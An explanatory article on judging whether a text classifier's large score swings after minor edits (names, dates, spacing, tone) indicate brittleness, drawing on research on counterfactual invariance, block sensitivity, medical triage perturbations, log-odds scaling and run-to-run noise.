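# Do large output swings from a minor input token show that a classifier is brittle?

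## What does it mean for a classifier to be sensitive to a minor token?

A text classifier assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or legitimate mail. Testers often find that a small edit, such as a different name or a new date, changes the output a lot. A classifier is brittle if its decisions change on an appreciable share of its intended inputs under changes that should not matter. A large change in output after a small edit is not enough to show this, although many testers take it as a sign of brittleness and are sometimes right.

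### Tokens, scores and decisions

Language models process text in short units called tokens. A common English word is usually one token, while a date or a rare surname may take several. Testers use "token" more loosely, and a minor token here is any small piece of the input (a word, name, date, space or metadata field) that a person would expect, perhaps wrongly, to be irrelevant to the label.

Most classifiers give a text a score between 0 and 1 for a given class, then assign the text to that class if the score is at or above a threshold. A change in the score after an edit is a swing, and a swing that crosses the threshold changes the decision, which is a flip. In *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019), a toxicity classifier gave "I hate Justin Timberlake" a score of 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" a score of 0.69. A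 forum that deletes everything at 0.80 or above would delete the first comment and keep the second. At a threshold of 0.60 it would delete both, and the same swing would have no practical effect.

Classifiers can produce their scores in quite different ways. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built three kinds of classifier for the single task of flagging conversations where an AI system's output could have serious real-world consequences.

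The researchers built one kind of classifier from a language model. They replaced its final layer, which predicts the next token from the model's internal state, with a simple classification layer, then trained the whole model on labelled text.

Another classifier was a language model prompted to choose a label, with no further training. The researchers gave the model the conversation and two possible continuations, one rating it high-stakes and the other low-stakes. The model assigns each continuation a log-likelihood, L(high) or L(low), and the score is e^L(high) / (e^L(high) + e^L(low)). Many users of prompted classifiers simply ask the model to write out a label or a number, which is a cruder method.

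The last was an activation probe. As a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token at every layer. A probe is a small classifier trained on these activations. McKenzie and colleagues took activations from layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta, combined them across the tokens into one number, and used a sigmoid function to convert it to a value between 0 and 1. Since the monitored model computes the activations anyway, running the probe took roughly a millionth as much computation as running a separate language model.

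How a probe combines tokens affects how much a minor token can change its output. Some of the probes took the maximum of the per-token scores, so a single token could determine the result by design. Others took an average, to which each token in a 200-token message directly contributes only 1/200, although it also changes the activations of later tokens.

### An invented example

Suppose a software company runs a classifier that marks support messages as "urgent" or "not urgent", with a threshold of 0.60. One message reads, "The invoice export failed again this morning. Can someone take a look?" A header above it gives the customer's account number and the date. When the date is 3 June, the score for "urgent" is 0.50 and the message goes to the ordinary queue. A tester then changes only the date, to 30 June. The score rises to 0.82, and the message goes to the engineer on call.

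The two versions are a counterfactual pair, two inputs that differ only in the feature under test. The swing is 0.32, and it is also a flip. The tester suspects that the classifier has picked up a silly habit about dates, but at least five other explanations fit the same two numbers:

- The date is relevant, because invoices fall due at the end of the month and a failed export on the 30th may do more harm than one on the 3rd.
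- The message is borderline, and near the middle of the scale a modest nudge produces a large change in the score (one reason to compare swings in log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)) for a score p).
- Repeated runs of the same input differ, so that a second run with the date 3 June might have given 0.75.
- The tester read the answer badly, for example by taking the probability from the wrong place in the model's output.
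- The edit changed something else along with the date, such as the length of the header or the way the text splits into tokens.

"Borderline" covers two situations, since informed people may disagree about a message on which the classifier is quite decided, and the reverse.

### Three claims about one swing

A classifier is sensitive to a minor token in a message if editing that token changes the output. This is the weakest conclusion a tester can draw, and it covers only one message and one edit. To support it, the tester needs to score each version enough times to show that the gap between them is larger than the variation across repeated runs. The result doesn't establish why the score changed or whether it would change on any other message.

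A stronger conclusion is that the classifier has a spurious dependence, meaning that it uses a feature that does not bear on the correct label. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) informally describes this as dependence on some aspect of the input that an analyst thinks should not matter. In the paper's formal version, X(z) is the text as it would have been if a feature Z had taken the value z, with everything else fixed. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′. The definition requires equality over essentially all texts, so one unequal pair of scores can suggest a failure of invariance but cannot show how far the failure extends.

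Even a well-documented failure of invariance does not show whether the dependence is spurious. Veitch and colleagues give the example of a program that predicts star ratings from film reviews and changes its prediction when a tester replaces "Adam Sandler" with "Hugh Grant". The names are a clue to genre, which may correlate with ratings in the training data. Veitch and colleagues argue that the analyst has to judge whether the program should use that clue for a particular purpose. The support desk has the same problem. Its staff may have labelled more messages urgent at the end of each month only because the queue was long and everyone was tense, in which case the date would predict the label in the training data but have no connection with any customer's need. Or month-end failures may really be worse. The scores 0.50 and 0.82 are equally compatible with both explanations.

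*Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models that rank search results favour recent text, using models from 2024 and earlier. In one experiment, a model chose the more relevant of two passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. The researchers then put the date 1980/01/01 in front of the chosen passage and 2025/01/01 in front of the other, and asked again. The preference reversed in up to 25% of cases on average. This is good evidence of sensitivity, but somewhat weaker evidence that the models treat a recent date as a mark of relevance, because the old date always went to the passage the model had just chosen. Every reversal was therefore counted as a preference for recent text, including any that an added line would have caused whatever it said, given how evenly matched the passages were. A preference for recent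 dates may well be the main cause, but separating the two explanations requires a comparison run with the same date on both passages or with the dates exchanged.

A classifier is brittle if changes that should not matter often change its decisions. Measuring this requires probe inputs (inputs chosen to test the classifier) that resemble the intended ones, a set of such changes, and a count of the decisions that change. Spurious dependence on a token does not guarantee brittleness. If the date moves every score by 0.03 and few messages score close to the threshold, the support desk's classifier has a real defect that rarely affects a customer. Many small dependences can also add up to brittleness, even if no single one is large.

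Medical triage is a real counterpart to the support desk. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to decide whether a patient could manage at home, needed to see a clinician in person, or needed a test or referral. They rewrote the cases to swap or remove the patient's gender, or to make the tone more colourful or more hesitant. They measured accuracy against the majority vote of three physicians on the original text. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 91.7% on the original cases, slightly above the physicians' 90.5%. Its accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points when the tone was colourful.

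A colourful rewrite might change the medical content as well as the style, so the researchers repeated the analysis on only those cases where the physicians' majority recommendation was the same for both versions. Averaged over the four kinds of rewriting, the physicians' accuracy changed by 0.8 points, while accuracy fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o, 13.0 for Qwen2.5-32B and 1.3 for MedGemma-27B. This comes much closer to demonstrating brittleness than any single pair of scores does, and the differences between models suggest that brittleness should be judged for a particular classifier under particular changes. But as Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge, an unchanged yes-or-no recommendation does not prove that two descriptions are clinically equivalent.

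A fall in accuracy also undercounts changed decisions, because some changes turn a wrong answer into a right one. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of meaningless pseudo-words in front of benchmark questions, which is far more than a minor token but just as irrelevant. The accuracy of Grok 4.20, run without reasoning, moved by only 0.1 points on a multiple-choice test called MMLU-Pro. Yet its chance of answering a given question correctly moved by 5.4 points on average, up or down, after the researchers subtracted the noise floor (the swing that repeated runs would show if the added text had no effect). The chance fell by 21.4 points on the worst-affected tenth of questions. GPT-5.5 was steadier, at 2.4 and 10.0 points, but its overall accuracy didn't reveal the instability either.

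The literature does not give these claims separate names. *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* (Li, Papay and Klinger, 2025) uses "prompt brittleness" for a model's sensitivity to small changes in the wording of a task, which is the weakest of the claims, though it distinguishes this from variation between repeated runs. In the paper's experiment, human annotators received some of the same altered instructions as the models, and the humans' answers shifted too, especially when the alteration replaced the set of labels or its format. Typing errors and a reversed order of labels affected the humans less than the models. A swing in a model's output is therefore poor evidence of a defect when careful people show the same swing.

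### Where the test comes from

Engineers and scientists who build numerical models were changing inputs and watching the outputs long before text classifiers existed. They call this sensitivity analysis. *An annotated timeline of sensitivity analysis* (Tarantola, Ferretti and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the study of how uncertainty in a model's output divides among the sources of uncertainty in its inputs. The paper traces the field through Ronald Fisher's work on the design of experiments in the 1920s and 1930s to the indices that the mathematician Ilya Sobol' introduced in 1993, which assign each input a share of the variance in the output.

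That field's dispute over local and global analysis applies directly to classifiers. Local analysis changes one input at a time around a single starting point, while global analysis varies all the inputs together over wide ranges. Local analysis takes less computation, and according to Tarantola and colleagues it is still the dominant practice in nearly every discipline. But it misses interactions, where two inputs matter jointly and neither matters alone. The tester who changed the date on one support message did a local analysis. The effect of 30 June might vanish or double with another account number in the header. To find out, the tester would need a sweep, which runs the same messages with many variations of the surrounding material.

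In a numerical model, a strong response to an input is a finding and usually no cause for alarm, since a model of a river ought to respond to rainfall. The idea that a response can be a failure came from software engineering. Programmers often cannot say what the correct output of a complicated program is, but they can say how two outputs should relate, and a metamorphic test checks that relation. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) brought the idea to language processing with CheckList, a method for testing a model's behaviour without access to its internals. In CheckList's invariance test, the tester takes a set of texts, which need no labels, applies an edit that should preserve the correct label, and compares the predictions before and after. A pair counts as a failure only if the predicted class changes and the probability moves by more than 0.1. The second condition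 excludes cases where a tiny change moves a score across the threshold. The test reports the failure rate over the whole set.

Ribeiro and colleagues ran the test on tweets to airlines, using commercial sentiment classifiers as they stood in late 2019. When they replaced one place name with another, Google's classifier failed on 20.8% of the tweets, Amazon's on 14.8% and Microsoft's on 7.0%. For personal names, the rates were 15.1%, 9.1% and 2.4%. They also warned that a model can pass a simple fairness test and still be unfair.

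The invented support message would fail the invariance test, since its class changes and its score moves by 0.32. That verdict depends on the tester's assumption that the edit doesn't change the correct label. The assumption usually looks safe for place names in complaints about airlines. Prabhakaran and colleagues, whose own method swaps people's names, point to sentences where it fails. "He is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" differ only in a name, but a sentiment classifier that scored them alike would be making a mistake.

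## When should one token change the answer?

In many tasks, a single word should change the answer. A reviewer who calls a film "not good" means the opposite of one who calls it "good", and a sentiment classifier that gave both the same score would be wrong. Negation also matters in natural language inference, where a classifier decides whether a premise implies a hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) gives the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" and the hypothesis "The differential will not grow". The label is contradiction, but it would no longer be contradiction without the "not".

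The parity function is the extreme case. Its input is a string of 1s and −1s, and its output is their product, which is +1 if the number of −1s is even and −1 if it is odd. The string 1, 1, 1 gives +1, 1, −1, 1 gives −1, and 1, −1, −1 gives +1. Changing any one symbol reverses the output, however long the string is, so a classifier that computed parity perfectly would change its answer after every such edit.

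### Block sensitivity

Computer scientists define the sensitivity of a function at an input as the number of symbols that would each, if changed alone, change the output. Parity on n symbols has sensitivity n at every input, the maximum. In *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021) adapted the idea to text. This was complicated because replacing a word at random usually produces nonsense, and sometimes only a change to a whole phrase can alter the meaning.

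Their definition starts from a function f that gives a text x a value between −1 and 1, such as a sentiment score stretched so that −1 is clearly negative and +1 clearly positive. Choose a set P of positions in the text, keep everything else fixed, and let a language model fill those positions with words that fit. The subset sensitivity is the variance of f over the fillings:

s(f, x, P) = Var( f(X) | X agrees with x outside P )

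To get the block sensitivity, divide the text into non-overlapping sets P₁, …, Pₖ, add up their subset sensitivities, and take the division that gives the largest total:

bs(f, x) = max Σ s(f, x, Pᵢ)

A place adds 0 to the total if every plausible filling leads to the same label, and 1 if the fillings split evenly between −1 and +1. Block sensitivity is therefore roughly the number of separate places where an ordinary change of wording could flip the label.

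In the paper's example "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior", suppose P contains only the word "funny". Of ten sampled fillings, "bleak" and "small" scored −1, "accurate" came up twice at −0.2, "sexy" scored 0.13, "true" 0.5 and "beautiful" 0.9, while "honest" and two repeats of "funny" scored +1. The mean is 0.21 and the mean of the squares is 0.62, so the variance is 0.62 − 0.21², or about 0.57 (the paper gives 0.58). In "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", the variance is 0 because the neighbouring adjectives made only compliments likely, and every filling for "gorgeous" scored +1.

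The "painfully funny" review has a block sensitivity of 1.88 over the whole text and has three separate places where a change can flip the label. The "gorgeous" review has a block sensitivity of 0.93 and one such place, and the sample that flipped its label changed nearly the whole sentence ("a farce of ideas squanders this movie").

Whether swapping a name should change the label depends on the task. In one entailment example, the premise is that Steve Jobs was attacked by other Apple executives and resigned from the company, and the hypothesis is "Steve Jobs worked for Apple". Hahn and colleagues found five places where a change could flip the label, including the name in the premise. If that name is changed to "Chris Cook", the premise no longer implies that Jobs worked for Apple. Name swaps work well as tests on complaints about airlines, where the label should stay the same, but a tester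 who applied the same standard here would count a correct response as a failure.

Hahn and colleagues estimated block sensitivity for 15 tasks. On simple text classification, such as film sentiment, most inputs scored below three. Average sensitivity was highest for an entailment task, a paraphrase task and a set of pronoun puzzles, all of which need some reasoning. They then compared these averages with how much various models improved on always guessing the most common label. For a model that averages word vectors, the improvement shrank as sensitivity rose (a correlation of −0.71), and for an older kind of neural network trained from scratch the correlation was −0.82. RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, showed no such pattern (−0.05).

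A mathematical bound explains the simple model's trouble. Suppose a classifier computes features from windows of k neighbouring tokens, averages them over the text, and passes the average through a smooth function. Hahn and colleagues prove that its block sensitivity cannot exceed 2L²C²k², where C limits the size of the features and L limits the steepness of the function. The bound does not grow with the length of the text, so on long inputs such a classifier cannot respond strongly enough in enough places to represent a function like parity. This bound does not apply to an activation probe that averages over tokens, because each activation already depends on much of the preceding text.

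Hahn and colleagues used RoBERTa's predictions in place of correct labels, so a high estimate might reflect RoBERTa's own brittleness. To check this, they had people label the fillings for 60 film reviews and 30 entailment items. Estimates from the human labels correlated with the original ones at 0.85 and 0.91, and the entailment items remained far more sensitive than the reviews. The human estimates for entailment were somewhat lower than RoBERTa's, so some of RoBERTa's sensitivity may have been excessive, but most of it came from the task.

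A task that requires sensitivity therefore has many ordinary inputs where a small edit changes the correct label. To judge whether a classifier was right to change its output, a tester has to know how the edit affects the correct label, and researchers disagree about how to determine that.

### What makes a feature spurious?

In *Competency Problems* (2021), Gardner, Merrill and colleagues took the strictest position, that in a complex language task no single feature should carry any information about the label by itself. Every correlation between one feature and the label is then spurious. With two classes, this means p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every feature xᵢ. For example, most film reviews that contain the word "amazing" are positive, but in their view this reflects how reviewers happen to use the word more than it reflects an understanding of language. A competent reader knows that "amazing"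 also appears in sarcasm and after negations.

They also explain how such correlations get into a dataset. Suppose "amazing" is equally common in positive and negative examples, but the person collecting them discards a share r of the negative ones that contain it, perhaps because they sound unnatural. For every 100 positive examples with the word, 100(1 − r) negative ones remain, so the positive share is 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.5, 67% of the remaining examples with the word are positive. Collecting more data in the same way does not change the imbalance.

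Models pick up these imbalances. Gardner and colleagues gave single words, with no other text, to a model trained on SNLI, a large inference dataset. On average, the model put 8 to 15 percentage points more probability on a class when the word was strongly associated with that class in the dataset than when it was weakly associated.

This is a good argument about datasets, but it doesn't help much in judging output swings. If the symbols in a parity string are random, no single symbol gives any information about their product, so parity satisfies the condition even though changing any one symbol changes the correct answer. Most people who run a classifier want it to be accurate, and Gardner and colleagues concede that using "amazing" helps to classify reviews accurately.

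*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) shows that a word's correlation with a label doesn't determine whether changing the word changes the label. In its toy language, each sentence has a dish, a linking verb and an adjective, as in "the pizza was delicious". Suppose that 80% of the sentences about pizza are positive and 80% of those about sushi are negative. "Pizza" then predicts a positive label, but replacing it with "sushi" never changes a sentence's sentiment. Now suppose that "was" and "wasn't" are equally common in positive and negative sentences. Neither "wasn't" nor "delicious" then predicts the label alone, although replacing either with its opposite reverses the label (this is parity with two symbols). In real data nearly every word correlates with some label, and Eisenstein concludes that identifying the harmful correlations requires knowledge of the task.

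Joshi and colleagues offer a way to put that knowledge to work. They describe a feature by two probabilities:

- The probability of necessity concerns texts that have both the feature and the label. It is the chance that the correct label would change if something else that fits the context replaced the feature.
- The probability of sufficiency concerns texts that have neither. It is the chance that putting the feature in would produce the label.

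A director's name in a film review, such as "Spielberg", is irrelevant because it has low necessity and low sufficiency for the sentiment. "Not" is often necessary for a contradiction but far from sufficient, so a classifier should respond to it without relying on it alone. The necessity of "amazing" depends on the surrounding text. Changing the adjective in "the pizza was amazing" could easily reverse the sentiment, but a review with five other compliments would stay positive without the word.

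Context can also reverse whether a word matters. Joshi and colleagues pair the premise "The woman was happy" with a hypothesis in which the woman angrily remarks "This will not work!". The sentences still contradict each other without the "not". And the film title "Titanic", which is normally irrelevant to sentiment, matters a lot in a review that puts another film on a similar level.

A tester can swap an irrelevant feature and expect the prediction to hold. That test doesn't work for a necessary feature, because a good classifier should change its prediction, so the tester has to keep the feature and vary the rest of the text. Varying the rest can introduce other causes of error. Joshi and colleagues examined whether a RoBERTa model relied too heavily on word overlap between premise and hypothesis as a sign of entailment. On high-overlap pairs without entailment, the model was right 56.2%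 of the time in HANS, a purpose-built test set, but 93.6% in ordinary test data. The HANS sentences also contained constructions that were rare in training, such as "Probably the artists saw the authors", so some of the errors may have had little to do with overlap.

Veitch and colleagues call a classifier counterfactually invariant to a feature if changing that feature doesn't change the prediction, but they leave the choice of feature to the analyst. Nobody would choose "not" for a sentiment classifier. The choice is less clear for "amazing" when the task is something other than sentiment. In one of their examples, a program predicts how many shoppers will mark a product review as helpful, and its prediction changes when "Great shoes!" becomes "Bad shoes!". Praise by itself shouldn't make a review helpful. But an enthusiastic customer may write a longer and more detailed review, which is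 more helpful, so some of the connection between praise and helpfulness is legitimate.

Joshi and colleagues object that Veitch and colleagues' main results assume a purely spurious association, in which the feature has no such legitimate connection with the label. They think features like "not", which do affect the label, are more common in language tasks. This limits how widely the theory applies, but the definition still holds if there are good grounds for choosing the feature.

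The date in the header of a support message is a harder test for all three views. Suppose messages sent on the 30th are more often urgent than those sent on the 3rd. Under Gardner and colleagues' standard, that alone makes the date spurious, even if customers really do face invoice deadlines at the end of the month. This would be an odd rule for a support desk to follow. Veitch and colleagues' standard depends on what causes the association. Ignoring the date would improve the classifier if the association came only from the staff's labelling habits, but would make it worse if the deadlines are real.

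Joshi and colleagues' probability of necessity turns the dispute into a question people can answer. The desk could take 100 messages that were urgent on the 30th and ask experienced staff to judge them as if they had arrived on the 3rd. If 25 would no longer be urgent, the date's probability of necessity is 0.25. The classifier ought to change its decision on those 25 messages and keep it on the other 75. A failed invoice export might well be among the 25, but a forgotten password probably wouldn't be.

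### Spacing, tone and gender in medical messages

A real dispute of this kind concerns medical advice. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) edited patients' messages in nine ways that they considered clinically irrelevant and checked whether language models changed their treatment advice. The main experiment used 61 cancer cases, each with a GPT-4-written summary and a patient's question, and 147 health questions from Reddit. The researchers had already removed cases where sex is plainly relevant to the condition, such as ovarian and prostate cancer.

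Simple rules made five of the edits, which added spaces, typing errors or exclamation marks, or put the text entirely in lower or upper case. For the other four, a small language model rewrote the message to swap the patient's gender, remove it, or make the language more uncertain or more colourful. Four models, all from 2024 or earlier, then answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient should manage at home, should see a clinician, and should get a resource such as a test or referral. Gourabathina and colleagues report these average shifts for seven of the edits:

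| Edit | Manage at home | See a clinician | Test or referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9% | 5.4% | 6.9% |
| Uncertain language | 9.8% | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| Gender swapped | 7.8% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| Gender removed | 7.4% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Typing errors | 7.0% | 3.1% | 0.9% |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8% | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| Extra spaces | 6.4% | 0.9% | 0.3% |

The extra spaces are the clearest case of an irrelevant change, because they alter no words and are very unlikely to affect a doctor's decision to send a patient home. The 6.4% shift in advice about managing at home is therefore good evidence that the model responds to something irrelevant, as long as the shift exceeds the variation between repeated runs. The 0.3% shift for tests and referrals was not statistically significant. Typing errors are nearly as clear a case, although an error in a drug name or dose could matter.

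Edits to tone produced the largest shifts in the table, but they are also the least clearly irrelevant. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) includes tone rewrites similar to those in *The Medium is the Message*, and one of its instructions to the rewriting model is "Add uncertain language to this patient message to make the patient sound more unsure." If a patient was sure that the pain began on Tuesday and now only thinks so, the reader has weaker evidence. The colourful rewrites in Gourabathina and colleagues' study also made the cancer messages about 15% longer on average, and describing a symptom more vividly can easily make it sound worse.

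Gender is also difficult, because removing conditions that affect only one sex still leaves others whose risks differ between the sexes. One message printed in the paper comes from a 55-year-old woman with heart flutters who asks when she would need medicine to prevent a stroke. Doctors have long based that decision partly on a risk score, CHA₂DS₂-VASc, that adds a point for female sex, although European guidelines dropped the point in 2024. If swapping the gender in this message changed a model's advice, the change might reflect prejudice or a rule that cardiologists disagree about.

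*Sense and Sensitivity*, the later triage study by Gourabathina and colleagues, partly answers this objection by comparing the models with physicians. No physician saw two versions of the same case, so none could repeat an earlier answer. Where the physicians' majority advice stayed the same across versions, they had in effect found the edited detail unnecessary to the label. In those cases, GPT-4o still lost 6.0 percentage points of accuracy on whether the patient needed to see a clinician, and Qwen2.5-32B lost 16.3. MedGemma-27B lost only 0.2 points on that question but 3.7 on whether the patient could manage at home. Some of the models were clearly too sensitive to tone or gender, but showing this required the physicians' answers as well as the models' swings.

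### When the answer should change and doesn't

A tester can also remove something that the answer depends on and see whether the model responds to the change. Clarke, Karn and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst did this in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026). They generated 9,866 new questions of ten types with CLADDER, a program released in 2023 that produces yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Each question states which things affect which, gives some probabilities, and then asks, for example, whether a treatment makes an outcome more likely.

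They first removed the background conditions, the description of causes, or both. Without these, many of the questions have no unique answer, because the same probabilities are compatible with different causal effects. Yet the accuracy of five frontier models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Some of this stability is reasonable, because about an eighth of the questions are of a type called "marginal", which asks for the overall probability of an outcome. Anyone can calculate that from the stated numbers without knowing what causes what.

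The researchers then kept the background and removed the first probability, the second, or all of them. They expected accuracy to fall to chance (50%). It fell further than before, so the models had used the numbers to some extent, but it stayed 11 to 21 points above chance.

One explanation is how CLADDER's questions are constructed. In one question type, the correct answer depends only on whether the question asks whether one thing affects another or whether it doesn't. In another, comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease" is nearly always enough to find the answer. Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple classifier built from many decision trees, on superficial features such as the question's length, certain phrases and a few of the numbers. It reached 87% accuracy without representing causes. Four open-weight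 language models that began at 52% to 64% accuracy passed 80% after training on 2,000 CLADDER examples.

Clarke and colleagues think the frontier models were probably trained on CLADDER questions and learned the dataset's patterns. This is plausible, but nobody outside the companies can inspect the training data, and a model could also guess some answers from everyday knowledge of the situations described. They also found that on CounterBench, a separate test of causal reasoning, the frontier models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, while the random forest trained on CLADDER scored 79.1%. If the frontier models had learned shortcuts, they were apparently different from the random forest's.

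The models also reacted strongly to words that should have mattered little. The researchers gave GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, marginal questions and deleted one token at a time, running each original question and each altered version 100 times. The model answered one question correctly in all 100 runs, but its accuracy fell to about 0% after they deleted "hard" from "hard-working". On a nearly identical question with different variable names, its accuracy started at 8% and rose to nearly 100% when they deleted any one of several tokens.

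With 100 runs per condition, chance is not a plausible explanation for a change that large. But the edit leaves the fragment "-working" in the text, which is odd English and damages the name of one of the quantities in the question. A human reader would probably work out the intended name easily, so the collapse still looks like a fault, though it may partly be one in handling damaged text. Out of 1,200 marginal questions, the paper shows these results for only a few in its main text and a random sample of 25 in an appendix, and it gives no overall rate of such collapses. Whether the model reasons step by step probably matters too. GPT-5.2 answered 74.9% of the marginal questions correctly without step-by-step reasoning and 99.1% with it, and the deletion results appear to come from runs without it. GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model, reached 90.2% without reasoning.

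The deletions that barely moved the models are in some ways the more worrying result. The large cuts often removed information that a sound answer required, so a tester who saw accuracy drop by only a point or two might have wrongly called the models robust. A small swing is reassuring only if the edit should not have changed the answer. A support classifier that marks every message "not urgent" will never respond to a date, a name or a stray space, but it will miss every emergency. If the tester changes "The invoice export failed again this morning" to "The invoice export worked again this morning" and the score for "urgent" stays at 0.50, a steady score when the date changes hardly matters.

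## How large must a swing be to count?

Suppose the support desk has good reason to think the date should not affect whether a message is urgent. The score still rose from 0.50 to 0.82 when the date changed. The same influence that produced this swing of 0.32 would have moved the score of a message that started at 0.95 by only 0.04.

### The same evidence at different scores

Most classifiers compute a score in two steps. They combine everything in the input into a number z, which can take any value, and then turn z into a score with the sigmoid function:

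p = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Solving for z gives z = ln(p/(1−p)), so z is the log-odds of the score. For a prompted classifier that compares the log-likelihoods of two answers, like the one McKenzie and colleagues built, the log-odds are L(high) − L(low).

Bayes' rule explains why this scale suits evidence. Suppose the date 30 June is 4.5 times as common among urgent messages as among the rest, whatever the rest of the message says. A classifier that used the date correctly would multiply the odds of "urgent" by 4.5 for every message that contains it, which adds ln 4.5, or about 1.5, to the log-odds.

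The effect on the score depends on the starting point. Differentiating the sigmoid gives

dp/dz = e^−z / (1 + e^−z)² = p(1 − p)

This slope peaks at 0.25, when p is 0.5. At 0.05 or 0.95 it is 0.0475, about a fifth as steep. The slope is only accurate for small shifts, so for a shift of 1.5 the tester has to convert to log-odds, add 1.5 and convert back:

| Starting score | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | New score | Swing |
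|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −2.94 | −1.44 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.50 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 4.44 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The date has the same effect on the log-odds at a score of 0.50 as at 0.95, even though it changes the score about eight times as much at 0.50. Log-odds are therefore the right scale for comparing a token's influence across inputs, especially if some are borderline.

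Log-odds can mislead at the extremes. A move from 0.0001 to 0.001 is a shift of 2.3, larger than the one in the support message, but it would make no practical difference. A score of exactly 0 or 1 has infinite log-odds, and a classifier that writes out rounded numbers will often produce such scores. Comparing classifiers by log-odds is also risky, because an overconfident classifier has larger log-odds for the same information.

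### Flips and their cost

The desk either calls the engineer or leaves the message in the ordinary queue, so anyone measuring the harm from the date should count how often it flips that decision rather than how far it moves the log-odds.

The desk's threshold of 0.60 corresponds to log-odds of 0.41. If the date adds 1.5 to every message's log-odds, it flips the messages that started between −1.09 and 0.41, or scores from 0.25 up to 0.60. If 3% of the desk's messages fall in that band, 3% flip. With a less confident classifier, the share might be 40%, even though the date has the same influence. A log-odds shift of 0.1 would flip only the messages with starting scores between about 0.576 and 0.60.

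Flips also differ in cost, which a count of flips doesn't measure. Suppose an unnecessary call costs the desk £300 and a missed urgent message costs £200. If the original score p is an accurate probability, calling has an expected cost of 300(1 − p) and not calling has an expected cost of 200p. The two are equal at p = 0.60, which justifies the threshold. If the date wrongly pushes a message from 0.58 to above the threshold, the expected cost rises from £116 to £126. For a message that started at 0.25, it rises from £50 to £225.

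Some users don't have a threshold. If the desk used the score to sort its queue, the tester should check how many places a message moves.

### Measuring name swaps in online comments

Prabhakaran and colleagues had to deal with the difference between scores and decisions in their 2019 study. They took 1,000 online comments from each of four collections and replaced a pronoun in each comment with the names of controversial public figures. They then defined several measures, of which these are the most useful here:

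- Score sensitivity belongs to one name. It is the average change in the score when that name replaces the pronoun.
- Score deviation belongs to a whole list of names. For each comment, it takes the standard deviation of the scores across the names, then averages this over the comments.
- Label distance concerns decisions. If A is the set of comments labelled toxic before the swap and B is the set labelled toxic afterwards, it is 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, averaged over the names.

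On the Reddit comments, some names raised the toxicity score by over 0.03 on average and others lowered it by almost 0.02. The score deviation was about 0.02 in all four collections. These figures look small partly because they are averages. For a single comment, the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring name was over 0.10 on average. Score sensitivity can even be zero when the swings are large, as it would be for a name that raised half the scores by 0.1 and lowered the other half by 0.1.

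The swings were larger in comments with weaker signs of toxicity, with a correlation of −0.48 between swing size and original score. The sigmoid may account for part of this, because very toxic comments lie on the flat upper end of the curve. But the curve is equally flat for scores near 0, so it alone would produce the largest swings in the middle of the scale. Measuring the shifts in log-odds would help show how much of the pattern comes from the sigmoid.

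The label distance ranged from 0.10 to 0.40, depending on the threshold, compared with a score deviation of 0.02. However, the label distance leaves out every comment that was non-toxic both times. Suppose a classifier labels 50 of 1,000 comments toxic, and a name swap removes five of them and adds five others. The two sets of toxic comments then share 45 out of a combined 55, so the label distance is 0.18, although only 1% of all decisions changed. The label distance is more relevant to people whose comments a forum deletes. The choice of names probably raised both measures, because Prabhakaran and colleagues deliberately picked people who attract controversy.

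### The noise floor

A tester can get a swing without changing anything. A language model gives every possible next token a probability and usually picks one at random in proportion, with a setting called temperature controlling how random the choice is. Suppose a tester asks a prompted classifier for a label 20 times under each date and uses the share of "urgent" answers as the score. If the true rate is p and there are n runs per condition, the difference between the two shares has a standard error of

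√(2p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.5 and n = 20, the standard error of the difference is about 0.16. An apparent swing of 0.3 is less than two standard errors, and two sets of 20 runs on the identical message would differ by at least that much about 8% of the time. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes 200 runs per condition. This noise is also greatest in the middle of the scale, because it too depends on p(1 − p). At a true rate of 0.95, the standard error with 20 runs is 0.07.

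Testing more messages doesn't remove the problem if the tester averages the sizes of the swings and ignores their direction. With a standard error of 0.16, a date that had no effect would still show an average swing of about 0.13. That is why Zhang, Koyejo and Yang subtracted the noise floor in their experiment with meaningless pseudo-words. The simplest way to measure the noise floor is to do two separate sets of runs on the unedited message and calculate the swing between them the same way as for the edited message.

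Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured how much verdicts vary in two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. Each model picked the better of two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question, at a temperature of 1. On average, about 14% of the verdicts disagreed with the model's most common verdict on that question. The rate varied widely between questions. GPT-4.1-mini never changed its verdict on ten of them, but on another its most common verdict accounted for only 44% of the runs. A tester therefore can't assume that the noise measured on one message applies to the rest.

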